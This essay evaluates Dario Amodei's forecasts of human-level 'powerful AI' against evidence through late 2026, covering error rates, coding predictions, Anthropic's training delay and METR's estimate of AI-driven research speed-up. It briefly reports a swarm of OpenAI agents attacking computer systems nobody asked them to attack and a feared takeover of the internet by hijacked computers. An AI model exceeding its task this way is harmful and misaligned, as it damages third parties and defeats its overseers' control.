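A hallucination rate would not include some of the errors that are hardest to catch. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise where teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. Most participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without it. But the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing work of only shallow relevance and overestimating how new an idea was. A check for invented sources would not catch a citation like that, because the paper exists. It takes someone who knows the field to see that the paper doesn't support the point.

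This is also a reason to be careful with tests built from users' complaints, as OpenAI's section on flagged cases appears to be. Such cases are useful because they come from actual use, but they include only the errors that somebody noticed. If a model's mistakes became harder to spot, it could draw fewer complaints without becoming more accurate.

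## How does the claim fit Amodei's forecasts of human-level AI?

Amodei compared models with people to answer an objection to his forecasts that AI would reach human level within a few years. Many people doubted that a system that makes things up could count as generally intelligent. He argued that people get things wrong all the time and still count as intelligent, so if models get things wrong no more often, errors alone can't rule out AGI. He thought nothing else ruled it out either, because he saw no hard block on what AI could come to do.

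Intelligent people make mistakes, but they keep their jobs partly because they learn from being corrected. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on this in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel said that models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, and that he still hired people for such work because he couldn't help a model improve over time as he could an employee. Amodei replied that a model can learn a lot from the material it is given, perhaps the equivalent of days of human learning. He saw a good chance that lasting on-the-job learning would arrive within a year or two, and thought AI could get most of the way without it.

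The step from error rates to AGI is weaker because it treats all errors as equal. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A person who errs on 3% of the steps but corrects nine mistakes out of ten leaves 0.3% of the steps wrong and finishes the task about 74% of the time. A model errs on only 1% of the steps but is so confident that it corrects none of its mistakes. It finishes about 37% of the time, so it fails more than twice as often as the person despite making a third as many mistakes.

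Amodei could answer that noticing mistakes is one more skill models will pick up. In a footnote to his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he concedes that models and people have different strengths and weaknesses, but adds that models are "advancing fairly uniformly along every dimension", so these differences may not matter in the end. The 2026 hallucination results don't fit this very well, since some new models gave more wrong answers than the ones they replaced.

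Amodei has sometimes been more cautious about hard blocks. In November 2024 he told Bloomberg that something might block progress and that powerful AI might not arrive for a century, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He told Patel that he had a little "fundamental uncertainty" about tasks where success is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also said that models' use of computers had to "pass a point of reliability", and that this was holding back deployment. So he accepts that errors can keep a model from being useful, even if they don't show that it lacks intelligence.

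The argument works best if AGI means a system roughly as capable as an ordinary person, because television presenters and politicians, Amodei's examples of people who get things wrong, are then a fair comparison. But he prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and better at computer-based work than the most capable people alive. A system that erred as often as a politician would fall well short of that. His argument therefore applies to a weaker kind of AGI than the one he forecasts. It applies even less to Hassabis's definition, under which a single obvious flaw can count against a system however rarely it errs on average.

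### Forecasts before and at the conference

In 2023, Patel asked Amodei what to expect in three years. Patel later recalled Amodei predicting a system that would be hard to tell apart from "a generally well-educated human" over an hour's conversation. Patel thought Amodei had been right but found the result unsatisfying, because he had assumed such a system could also automate large parts of white-collar work.

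Amodei defined powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, and summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* reported. The following month he told Bloomberg that 2026 was the earliest date and not necessarily the most likely one, though he would bet on it arriving this decade.

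The forecast then became firmer, but its dates and certainty varied, so any judgment of its accuracy depends on which version is used. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and cited the essay as its source. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from late 2025 by an AI safety group, quotes the submission and notes that some of the company's other statements sound less certain. Also in March 2025, Amodei was less certain in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said it would take two years, three, or "maybe four", and put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. That would mean 2027 at the earliest and perhaps 2029. In early 2026 he told Patel he had predicted in the essay that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", though he called this a hunch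 that could be off by a year or two.

The same talk, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, contains his best-known forecast about programming. He says that within three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. The first period ended in September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

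Redwood Research judged in late 2025 that the 90% forecast had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. A few months later, Amodei told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but his original sentence had no such limit. He also complained that people had taken him to mean companies would need 90% fewer engineers. That complaint is fair, because he had said in the same answer as the forecast that programmers would still have to decide what to build and judge whether a design was secure.

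The second part did not come true in the broad sense, though Amodei said only that it "may" happen. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that AI writes "most of the code at major AI companies", which is less than essentially all of it and covers only the companies most likely to use AI. The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up the work. In early 2026, when models were writing nearly all the code for some of his engineers, Amodei put the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15 to 20%.

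In April 2025, Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Zeff covered before the conference. The essay set researchers the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. Amodei could set this goal without thinking they were likely to reach it. The deadline hasn't passed yet, and "most" will be hard to check because nobody can count the problems a method misses.

At Code with Claude the next month, Amodei predicted that the first billion-dollar company run by one person would appear in 2026. The deadline for that forecast is the end of December. Judging it will require deciding whether "billion-dollar" refers to sales or valuation, and whether a founder who relies on contractors counts as working alone.

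### From forecasting to slowing down

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated his 2024 definition of powerful AI word for word and wrote that it could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. In October 2024, one to two years had meant late 2025 to late 2026. By January 2026 it meant 2027 or 2028, so the early end of his range had moved later by more than a year in fifteen months. He wrote that there was only "a decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years, and a very strong chance in the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) turned this into a "strong belief" that the world would face it within a year or two.

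The essay also repeats the forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. Amodei explained that this disruption could take longer to arrive than powerful AI because society takes time to absorb a technology. That is plausible, but it means slow change in the job market would not count as evidence against his main forecast.

Amodei told Patel he was 90% sure of a country of geniuses within ten years, and had a roughly 50/50 hunch that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. When Patel brought up people who think AGI is basically here and just hasn't spread through the economy, Amodei replied, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." He said everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed.

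In the January essay, Amodei had called the idea of even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but by September he wanted to slow it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

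On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had acted on this view by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement from his new essay. Amodei wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable, according to Lotz's Axios article *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

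The delay makes the forecasts harder to judge, because Amodei is now deliberately slowing part of what he is forecasting. It also makes the company's date harder to meet. Pretraining a large model usually takes months, so one that Anthropic starts in January will probably not be ready in early 2027. If powerful AI arrives by then, it will more likely come from a model that already exists or from another company.

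### Has powerful AI arrived?

Amodei's 2024 definition has six parts, and AI in December 2026 meets some of them much better than others.

| Part of the definition | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Met in parts of mathematics, but not clearly in most fields |
| Can use everything a remote worker uses, with more skill than the most capable people | Models have most of the tools, but not that level of skill across the board |
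| Completes tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own | Often manages a day or more in software; people usually direct longer projects |
| Controls robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Possible, but limited by how well the model uses the computer |
| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Mostly a question of hardware, which Amodei expected by about 2027 |
| Copies work separately or together | Met, though not always as their makers intend |

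The examples in the first part include proving unsolved theorems and writing "extremely good novels". In January, Amodei wrote that models were only beginning to make progress on unsolved math problems, and they have since solved some famous ones. Novels are much harder to judge, and in early 2026 he still named them as a task he felt slightly unsure about. Success in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, is therefore only limited evidence about the other fields on his list.

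The third part has probably changed the most. In the January essay, Amodei cited an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Models can now often do a day's work or more. But 50% reliability is a low standard for a "smart employee", and none of the models in Hong's test met Epoch AI's standard for one. The OpenAI agents that worried Amodei in September are evidence for the last part, because they were cooperating very well.

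Powerful AI, as Amodei defined it, has not fully arrived. That doesn't refute his "as early as 2026", which was only an earliest date. Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027" is a firmer forecast, and a Redwood Research post proposed a test for it. Under this test, the forecast fails if by the start of July 2027 AI clearly can't do any of three things: run AI research with almost no human involvement, do nearly all the remote work of a typical scientific laboratory or company, or do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The post put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

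The best outside evidence on the first of these comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks and described Anthropic as developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago.

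The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

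This supports Amodei's statement that progress has sped up mainly because of AI, though METR's figures date the change to late 2025, well before the summer. If METR is about right, AI's contribution has also grown well beyond the 15 to 20% Amodei estimated early in the year, although the two figures measure somewhat different things. Redwood Research had expected AI to make engineers at leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027, with a smaller effect on overall progress. The real effect may already be larger than that.

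But a doubling falls far short of AI research that runs without people. Redwood Research's post also sketched a timeline on which Anthropic's forecast would come true, with AI able to do virtually all research engineering by December 2026. METR's finding doesn't show this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of automation. Powerful AI by early 2027 still looks unlikely, but the case for scepticism now depends more on how much is left to automate than on slow progress.

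### Is it salesmanship?

AI companies benefit if people believe that AI will soon be able to do almost anything, and a CNN columnist dismissed Amodei's forecasts as salesmanship for that reason. Amodei has said that calling his warnings marketing is wrong. When the host of the CFR talk raised the same suspicion about Anthropic's mission, Amodei pointed to things the company had done at a cost to itself. It had paid for interpretability research for years before it had any commercial use, and had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out.

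Those examples are better evidence than a denial, but they mainly show that Anthropic cares about safety. Someone can care about safety and still exaggerate how soon powerful AI will arrive. A better test of whether Amodei believes his dates is whether he acts on them. Patel asked him why Anthropic isn't buying as much computing power as it can if a country of geniuses worth trillions of dollars is a year or two away. Amodei said that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon the revenue would follow, and that a company that bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year too early would go bankrupt. This answer is sensible, and it also shows that he would not bet the company on the technology paying off on the fastest schedule.

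Critics have also asked whether Amodei's policies match his timeline. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected to the remedies. Amodei wanted to start with laws requiring companies to be transparent and add stricter rules as evidence came in, which the article called "dangerously naive" if powerful AI was one or two years away. His November proposals come closer to matching his timeline. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law with mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

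Amodei has, however, begun to sound more optimistic about jobs. Fortune (2026) noted the shift in his economic arguments in May and offered two explanations: he had changed his mind because of new evidence, or his talk of a jobs "bloodbath" had become too damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon. Both explanations could be true.

The training delay is the strongest evidence that Amodei means what he says, because Anthropic loses time to rivals who, by his account, are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. The delay is also good publicity for a company that presents itself as the careful one, and Lotz noted that Amodei announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Even if he is sincere, his dates could be wrong. His 90% forecast about code was good advertising for a company that sells a coding tool, and it came true at Anthropic before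 there was good evidence that it had come true anywhere else.
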